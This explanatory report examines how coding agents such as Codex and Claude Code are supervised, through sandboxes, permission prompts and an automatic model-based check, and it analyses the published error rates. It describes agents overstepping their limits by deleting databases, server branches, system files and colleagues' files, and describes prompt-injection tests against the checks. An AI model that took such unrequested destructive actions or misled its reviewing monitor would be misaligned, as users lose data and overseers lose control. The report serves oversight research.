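When a task requires more, Codex asks for permission, such as to edit a file elsewhere on the computer or run a command that needs the internet. With tools that connect it to other services, Codex always asks before using one that the toolmaker has labelled destructive, so this protection depends on the toolmaker adding the label.

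The user then chooses who answers. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, listed three modes in September 2026 and recommended the first for most tasks:

| Mode | Inside the workspace | Outside it, or on the internet | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Edits files and runs routine commands | Pauses and asks | The user |
| Auto-review | The same | Sends the request for review | A second model |
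| Full access | The same | Goes ahead | Nobody |

Switching from the first mode to the second changes the reviewer but not the sandbox. In the desktop app, the second and third modes appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the settings. Users can also turn off prompts and keep the sandbox, in which case Codex does what it can within the sandbox's limits.

OpenAI's guide described an older option, "Full-auto", as the lower-risk preset, with the sandbox on and approvals available, although its name suggested that it removed all limits. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since removed the option. The same round of changes made the Linux and Windows sandboxes "fail closed", meaning that they block access when something goes wrong.

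Companies can lock these settings for their staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's employees can't select full access because an administrator's file permits only the two sandboxed modes. Codex can reach approved internet addresses without asking, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't reach blocked ones. OpenAI also logs requests, approvals and results so its security team can later work out why an agent did something.

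### When a second model answers

In auto-review, a separate model receives the proposed action with some recent context and allows or blocks it. Claude Code has a comparable check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users answered three prompts instead of 720.

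Most of that saving came from the sandbox, which removed about 93% of the actions from consideration before any model judged them. This part of the saving doesn't depend on the reviewer being right.

The reviewer approved 99% of requests in ordinary traffic, so it rarely gets in the way, but this doesn't show how often it is right, because most of those requests were probably harmless. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tested it on artificial cases. It blocked 99.3% of prompt injections meant to make the agent run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It blocked 90.3% of cases in which the agent was overeager, a category that includes irreversible operations nobody asked for. The PocketOS deletion would belong in this category. OpenAI was testing its own product on cases it had constructed, and the reviewer was GPT-5.4, which the company's later models have overtaken.

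Trębacz and colleagues say that the check is no guarantee and that testers managed to mislead it. It also covers only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent that deletes every file in the workspace doesn't trigger a review, because it has permission to do that. If an app keeps its live database as a file in the same folder, as small apps sometimes do, the default settings would not protect the database.

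Codex's defaults would have done better against a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Codex could have read the stray token, since it can read most files, but the call to Railway needed internet access and would have triggered a request for approval. Saving the database would then have depended on the person, or the reviewer, understanding what the command would delete.

### What sandboxes cost

Sandboxes block harmless actions along with harmful ones. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to wait for permission to fetch google.com. Some frustrated users switch to full access, and others write standing exceptions that are far too broad. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which removes most of the protection because a Python program can do almost anything. One settings file always allowed a command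 that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

A sandbox that is too restrictive also brings back approval fatigue, because each blocked action becomes another approval request. The designer has to allow enough actions that people leave the sandbox on.

Building that boundary can also take a lot of engineering. Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give it full access. Microsoft's disposable virtual desktop isolates programs well, but Wiesen rejected it because Codex has to work on the user's real files and tools, and because the Home editions of Windows don't include that desktop. The sandbox OpenAI settled on creates two extra user accounts, adds firewall rules and changes file permissions. Setting it up requires an administrator's consent, which an employee with a locked-down laptop may not be able to give.

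Blocking the internet also makes an agent less useful. Codex's default web search uses a stored index of pages instead of fetching live ones, which reduces exposure to prompt injection but may return outdated results. In some container setups, where a program already runs in an isolated environment, the Codex sandbox doesn't work. OpenAI then suggests giving Codex full access inside the container, but warns that a malicious project could steal anything in it, including the user's Codex credentials.

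A user may also overestimate what the sandbox covers. Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, doesn't cover tools connected from elsewhere. It also doesn't cover the agent's own file tools, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. In a November 2026 bug report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger puts the cost of one Codex session at more than $10,000. Codex's default sandbox doesn't allow changes to system files, so if this one user's account is accurate, the destructive commands probably ran with wider access than the default.

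A sandbox on the Mac mini would have done little by itself to protect Yue's emails, because they were on a server elsewhere and her agent had legitimate access to them. OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists the sandbox as one of several measures, along with trusted services outside the agent and a separate identity for the agent. An agent whose job is to clear out an inbox needs permission to remove messages, but the mail service can restrict it to moving them into a folder that the owner checks and then empties.

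## How people supervise a coding agent: Anthropic's usage study

Someone who starts a coding agent can approve each action or let everything run, and can watch the screen or come back an hour later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes which of these the company's customers chose. At the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code asked for approval by default before writing any file or running any command, so anyone who wanted fewer prompts had to change a setting. Anthropic made an automatic check the default only in August 2026.

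One of the study's two data sets comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Anthropic can link the requests in a session and see when the model started work, when it stopped and whether a person stopped it. But nearly all of this work is programming, where people can run the code to find out if it works. Supervision may look different in law or medicine, where checking an agent's output can take much more effort. The data also cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out agents that run from a script with nobody at the keyboard.

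The other set is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own products. The sample covers thousands of customers in many lines of work, but Anthropic can't join the calls into sessions. For each call, Anthropic sees only the call and the text that came before it, and doesn't know whether someone at the customer's company checks the result later. It often can't tell whether a call has real effects, since an agent that buys cryptocurrency may be running in a simulation. Agents that make many calls weigh more heavily in the sample, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of it.

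Outsiders can't check most of these figures against the raw data. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold such data and that the analyses they publish often answer the labs' own questions.

### How long Claude works and who stops it

A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic attributes the fall partly to the user base doubling between January and mid-February, and partly to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

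People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval, with no permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

According to Anthropic, letting Claude run and interrupting it go together. A newcomer who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step instead. An experienced user lets Claude run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the product that such a requirement would slow down, so its explanation deserves scrutiny.

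### Did people change, or did different people stay?

The approval and interruption curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Someone had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out. Such heavy users may have wanted auto-approval from the start, while people who disliked letting an agent work freely on their code may have tried it a few times and left. Anthropic doesn't report following the same people over time, so some of the rise could be due to which users stayed.

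Later evidence makes this more plausible. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how much autonomy they gave them in 11 kinds of work, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work only 2.1%. If people differ that much in how freely they delegate, the average can shift a good deal when some of them leave. (The researchers had first tried to ask about autonomy with Feng's five levels, but pilot participants found the options hard to interpret.)

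Some people may have turned the prompts off because of approval fatigue, which Willison also considers a real problem. Anthropic describes the rise in auto-approval as growing trust, but fatigue would produce the same rise.

### What an interruption means

The rise in interruptions is Anthropic's main evidence that experienced users are still paying attention. But the February study measured interruptions per turn, and some turns contain much more work than others. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, found that a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. If novices interrupted 5% of turns and experts 9%, as new and experienced users did in the February study, the rate per action would fall from 1% to 0.75%. The two studies grouped people differently, the first by number of sessions and the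 follow-up by knowledge of the task, but the calculation shows that people can interrupt more turns without watching more closely.

In the February study, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Some people had enough help to go on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). Anthropic's list of reasons, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't include stopping a dangerous action.

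In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 34% of developers said they intervene over a risky or destructive command, 35% when an agent is about to modify files it shouldn't touch, and 65% when it has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way. Developers could give several reasons, and a reason that comes up twice a year counted as much as one that comes up every day. The survey is therefore compatible with Anthropic's logs. People mostly interrupt to get better code, and may catch a dangerous command because they happen to be watching.

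Some interruptions are closer to a refusal. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents in public repositories. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends plan mode, although that tool makes up only 0.1% of all calls. The agent had just finished a plan, and the user stopped it before it changed any code. If Anthropic's count includes such cases, some of the interruptions in its 9% figure are rejected plans.

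Anthropic's explanation would be more reassuring if people who approve fewer actions made up for it with closer checks elsewhere, but Wu and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they didn't use more safeguards. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as internet access or reading secret files, without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. So a developer may read every line the agent writes and still approve a command that deletes a database without checking it closely. The data are self-reported and come from the 203 responses left after the researchers removed bots, duplicates and careless answers from 583 submissions.

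The shift that Anthropic describes is probably real, in that heavy users do turn off approval prompts and interrupt the agent. The study's figures are much weaker evidence that these users would catch a serious mistake.

### When Claude asks

Claude can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Others were to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to request a missing password or other access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

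Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Some reasons for stopping are better evidence of that sense than others. Asking what a vague request means is fairly good evidence, because the agent could have guessed and carried on. Stopping for a missing password is weaker evidence, since the agent has to stop whether or not it recognises any uncertainty.

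In Baumann and colleagues' Claude Code sessions, by contrast, people interrupted more often than the agent asked. The agent stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, and people interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. However, the researchers appear to count uses of Claude Code's built-in question tool, which would miss questions Claude types at the end of an answer. The developers studied are also early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of all sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. So it isn't clear whether Claude or the user stops the work more often, and the answer may depend on what counts as a question.

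In the same data, people pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted the agent only a tenth as often, so these developers did most of their supervising after it had stopped. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label the pushback. It agreed with human labels in 79 of 100 test cases, but even a sizeable error wouldn't close a tenfold gap. Reviewing afterwards works much better for code, which a developer can discard before anyone uses it, than for irreversible actions.

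### A million tool calls

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic sees the same pattern in Claude Code, since approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

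Session logs record how long a turn lasts and whether someone interrupted it, but these API figures depend on how Claude classified each call after reading it in context. Anthropic checked a set of these classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a call may contain a user's message only because an agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats the human-involvement figures as upper bounds.

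The 0.8% figure is less reliable. If Claude wrongly marked one reversible call in a hundred as irreversible, those mistakes alone would exceed it, and the opposite mistake could hide many irreversible calls. The figure also depends on using calls as the unit. Suppose the agent booking a trip to Lyon opens 120 web pages and then buys one non-refundable ticket. Less than 1% of its calls are irreversible, even though every trip it books includes one.

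Averages over so many calls also hide the cases that matter most. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most calls were low-risk, but the riskier groups of calls included moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records. The more autonomous groups included trading cryptocurrency for profit. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

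### Could people safely grant more autonomy?

Anthropic claims its data point to a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers three pieces of evidence. The longest turns lengthened gradually, without the jumps expected at each model release if capability were the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

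The METR comparison is the most striking but the least useful, because its two figures measure different things. METR's five hours is how long the task would take a person, and Anthropic's 42 minutes is how long the model ran. If the model works several times faster than a programmer, it could finish a five-hour job in well under an hour, and there would be no gap. METR's estimate also refers to tasks on which the model succeeds half the time, in tests where failure has no consequences. Few people would leave an agent alone with a live database if it failed half the time. Anthropic says that the two measures are not directly comparable and, in a footnote, that it doesn't reason from one to the other. It still concludes in the main text that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

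Running time is a poor measure of autonomy. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code records from companies in spring 2026, put the 99.9th percentile of running time at 94 minutes. In a small sample of these very long runs, one agent spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build to finish, and another checked something every ten minutes without producing any output. Jellyfish also found a less smooth trend than Anthropic had. After the release of Claude Opus 4.7, the longest turns on that model jumped above 150 minutes before settling near 90.

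The staff figures are better evidence that more independence can go with good results, but they don't show an overhang. If people intervene less after a model improves, the autonomy they grant may be rising only as fast as the model's abilities. Anthropic could test for an overhang by randomly assigning similar tasks to shorter or longer unsupervised runs and checking whether the longer runs produced worse results.

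Some evidence suggests that the extra autonomy has drawbacks. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The projects and people also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation.

### What has changed since February

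Later measurements of Claude Code don't show typical turns getting longer:

| | Anthropic | Jellyfish Research | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Spring 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | 1 minute, the shortest it records | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 94 minutes | 55 minutes |
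| Turns interrupted | 5% to about 9%, by experience | Not reported | 3.5% to 5.2%, by coding mode |

The columns cover different users, so comparing them can't establish a trend. But in Baumann and colleagues' data, the rates of questions, interruptions and pushback stayed fairly stable through September. Over the same months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Meanwhile, METR's estimate of the length of tasks Claude Code can do had reached 12 hours of human work.

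Anthropic's follow-up in June also measured who makes which decisions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude again classified the decisions. An exploratory study of developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), similarly found that oversight begins as early as configuration and planning. Developers who settle the goal and the agent's access before it starts have fewer problems to catch while it runs.

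Watching agents has also become harder, because one person may now have several running. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and employees have begun building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case, but the experienced users described in the February study can watch their agents and step in only if they have time to watch.

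Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the company's paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the waiting does little harm, and it gives someone a chance to read the agent's proposed next step.

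## Replacing permission prompts with an automatic check: Claude Code in 2026

At the start of 2026, Claude Code asked its user to approve every file edit and every command unless the user had changed the settings. By the autumn, a second model was approving or blocking most of these actions. Anthropic introduced this automatic check, called auto mode, in March as a preview on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed the switch that day. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode in the terminal on every plan, with a few exceptions, such as organisations set up for US health-privacy rules.

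Many users had turned off some or all of the prompts before then. By June, about half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules covered everything run through Python or a similar program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. Auto mode added a check for these users, though it removed one for people who still read every prompt.

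### What the check receives

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode sorts actions into three groups. It always allows file reads and searches, because they change nothing, and any action the user has allowed with a narrow rule. It suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the automatic check. Auto mode also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them through version control. Everything else goes to the check, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

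The check has two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. If the model allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could write something persuasive but false, such as "the user already approved this". It also removes the results of tool calls, so a prompt injection on a web page never reaches the check. When Anthropic left this material in, the check did worse on its test cases.

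If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel a particular job number, the check can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up, because the results are left out. Anthropic has since added some context. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to code, the check now receives a summary of which changes exist.

When the check blocks an action, the refusal goes to Claude, which looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts.

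### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers usually develop a new feature on a branch, which is a separate line of changes to the code. Old branches pile up on the programmer's computer and on the team's shared server. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" could mean either place, and Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on the server.

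In Anthropic's worked example, the agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones and tries to run a command to delete them. Listing the branches changes nothing, but the deletion has to pass the check. The first stage should flag it as destructive. In the second stage, the model compares the command with what the user wrote. It should block the deletion because the user asked for a clean-up without mentioning the server, and the deletion may be irreversible. The agent can then delete only the local branches, or ask the user.

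The check makes this decision without the list of branches, because that list is a tool result. The model has the pattern in the command, but no record of who created the matching branches or whether anyone still needs them.

A user who did mean the branches on the server can reply with permission, but according to the documentation, the message has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push", which means overwriting the history on the server, isn't enough because it doesn't name a branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user says it applies to later ones.

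Users can add restrictions in the same way. If a user writes "don't push", the check treats this as a reason to block pushes until the user withdraws the instruction. But the model finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, and compaction can remove it from the conversation, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction about the inbox. For a firm guarantee, the documentation recommends a deny rule in the settings, which the software applies without using a model.

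### The error rates from March

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

The second stage accounts for much of both figures. With the first stage alone, the check would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed only 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Anthropic chose to accept more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions, which is reasonable for a product meant to replace prompts.

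Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, so even if the 52 were a random sample of all such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample wasn't random and leaves out any damage that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the check may do worse on new ones.

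In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, as permission to overwrite history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The request to clean up old branches carries the same risk, since a model could take it as permission to delete them everywhere.

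### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

By August Anthropic had a much larger test, this time with human participants. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

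The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
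| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6%. That is six more than the check stopped alone, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt. The testers were a poor backup for the check in this test because they refused only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

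Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce the testers' decline, although people who sat through 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved so many dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

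Some users may not have understood what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Automatic approval, which some people turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, played a part in 80 reports, including some of those 31.

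People also seem to overestimate how carefully they read. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve by default. Knowing about the dangers doesn't appear to make developers more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

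### How far the experiment generalises

The testers were paid to work on code that wasn't their own, in an environment that would be deleted afterwards, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a programmer whose own database is at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but 13.6% could still be well below what people manage at work. Anthropic also designed the test, chose the dangerous commands and sells the product that performed better.

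Another experiment produced a much higher figure for people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

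The two results are compatible. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, including the amounts and recipients, and faced only 18 prompts, over a third of which they should have refused. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among routine ones. Some of Yan's seven actions were also mild enough that a user might have welcomed them. Of the participants who decided on every action themselves, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 35% let it read private messages. The share of bad actions that people stop therefore depends heavily on the information in the prompt and the number of other prompts they have to answer.

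In another version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed each action and passed the doubtful ones to the user. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, but the users then approved 46% of them. Claude Code's check avoids this problem by sending its refusals to the agent instead of the user. However, the user may not find out until later that the check blocked something they wanted.

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were also meant to be clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a model to judge than an action that is dangerous only because of what the user meant. Outside researchers have tested the harder kind. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 maintenance requests, including branch clean-ups, that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves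 LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reused those requests in November with newer models. The results for Claude Code's check vary enormously:

| Test | Unwanted actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 other calls |
| Ji and colleagues, April: vague requests | 70% of those checked | 32% |
| Anthropic, August: 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
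| Yang and colleagues, November: vague requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same actions, with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

On the vague requests in November, the check blocked 11 of 24 forbidden actions and 19 of 52 permitted ones. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the test gives no good evidence that the check could tell the two groups apart. Its results also varied between runs. The check missed 13 of the 24 forbidden actions the first time, but when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

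The April figure for all unwanted actions was worse, at 81%, because more than a third of the agents' changes were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check. Anthropic exempts these edits, reasoning that version control can reverse them. That works for program code, but not for files the user never put under version control.

The researchers chose requests on which agents go wrong, so their results don't show that the check misses most dangerous actions in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Also, many of the forbidden actions broke rules that nobody had told the agent. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the researchers counted deleting a colleague's files as an error. Across the three products Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke only unstated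 rules like this.

But Anthropic's design paper sets a stricter standard, under which everything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the check should have stopped the deletion of a colleague's files, even though no rule mentioned them.

The check made far fewer errors when requests stated their limits. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. On the same recorded actions, the check's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When Claude Code ran the tasks again with the added sentence, it proposed no forbidden actions. The check still refused some deletions of remote branches that the user had explicitly permitted. The researchers derived the added sentences from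 the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct, whereas real users will sometimes forget one.

Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This looks questionable, because a question such as "local branches or the ones on the server?" would supply the information that the check lacks.

### Attacks, and sessions outside the laboratory

Anthropic also hired two outside companies to attack the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in the final test, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples.

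Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. This result shows little about the check itself, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With auto mode off and no permission prompts, only 0.09% succeeded. OpenAI's equivalent made a clearer difference. Attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

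Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These users chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional in May and June. Those who turned it on may have been more experienced, or may have saved manual approval for their riskiest work. In either case, manual sessions would contain more harm even if the automatic check had no effect.

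The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish how often its safety systems flagged manual or auto mode sessions. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2.6% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred at the same rate in both, about six sessions in 10,000. The comparison may also be unfair to auto mode, because its sessions probably run longer and give an agent more chances to do damage. The figures are encouraging and rule out a large, obvious increase in harm among flagged sessions, but they can't show that the check caused the difference. Anthropic could test this by randomly giving some new users prompts and others auto mode.

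### Plans and single actions

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March, and suggests that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If only 3% of requests were objectionable, someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97%. The experiment is better evidence because it shows what people did when they should have refused.

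Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan appears once, at a natural pause, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, similarly found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives them the least.

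This suggests that people are more useful judging the direction of the work than judging each command. But rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a danger, because a user who merely prefers a different design will also press Claude Code's "No, keep planning" button. People who use plan mode have also often chosen to review the plan, while many people answering permission prompts are trying to get past them. Nobody has repeated the August experiment with plans, by hiding a dangerous step in one and counting how many people notice.

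A plan can also leave out details that matter. "Delete merged branches" could be a sensible line in a plan, but the pattern in the resulting command could still match a branch that a colleague is using. The first option on Claude Code's approval screen is to accept the plan and continue in auto mode, which leaves the check, rather than the user, to review that pattern. Approving a plan and then using auto mode makes sense if the plan states the limits, because tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that both the agent and the check do much better when given those limits.

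Asking less often may not keep people attentive forever. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed finished code from AI agents on public projects. They gave approval in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest, and wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, which the researchers couldn't measure, but reviewers of finished work may well tire as people who answer prompts do.

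In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when the instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of developers look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A product could therefore ask about the plan, unclear instructions and a few serious actions, and leave the rest to an automatic check. People might read the serious prompts if they were rare, although neither survey tested this.

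### High-stakes changes

Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In its March paper, it wrote that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand. When it made auto mode the default in August, it advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the check is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. His main objection, which he had already made in March, is that a model can answer differently each time. He has more trust in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access. Yang and colleagues later got varying results from identical actions, which supports his objection. The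 two protections can work together, and Anthropic recommended running auto mode in isolated environments in its launch announcement.

The advice to review important changes is sound, but the default makes it easy to forget. Permission prompts let the user notice an important command when it came up, whereas in auto mode the user has to anticipate it and either switch modes or write an "ask" rule, which brings back the prompt for a particular kind of command. For instance, a team could require a prompt before every push to the shared server and leave everything else to the automatic check.

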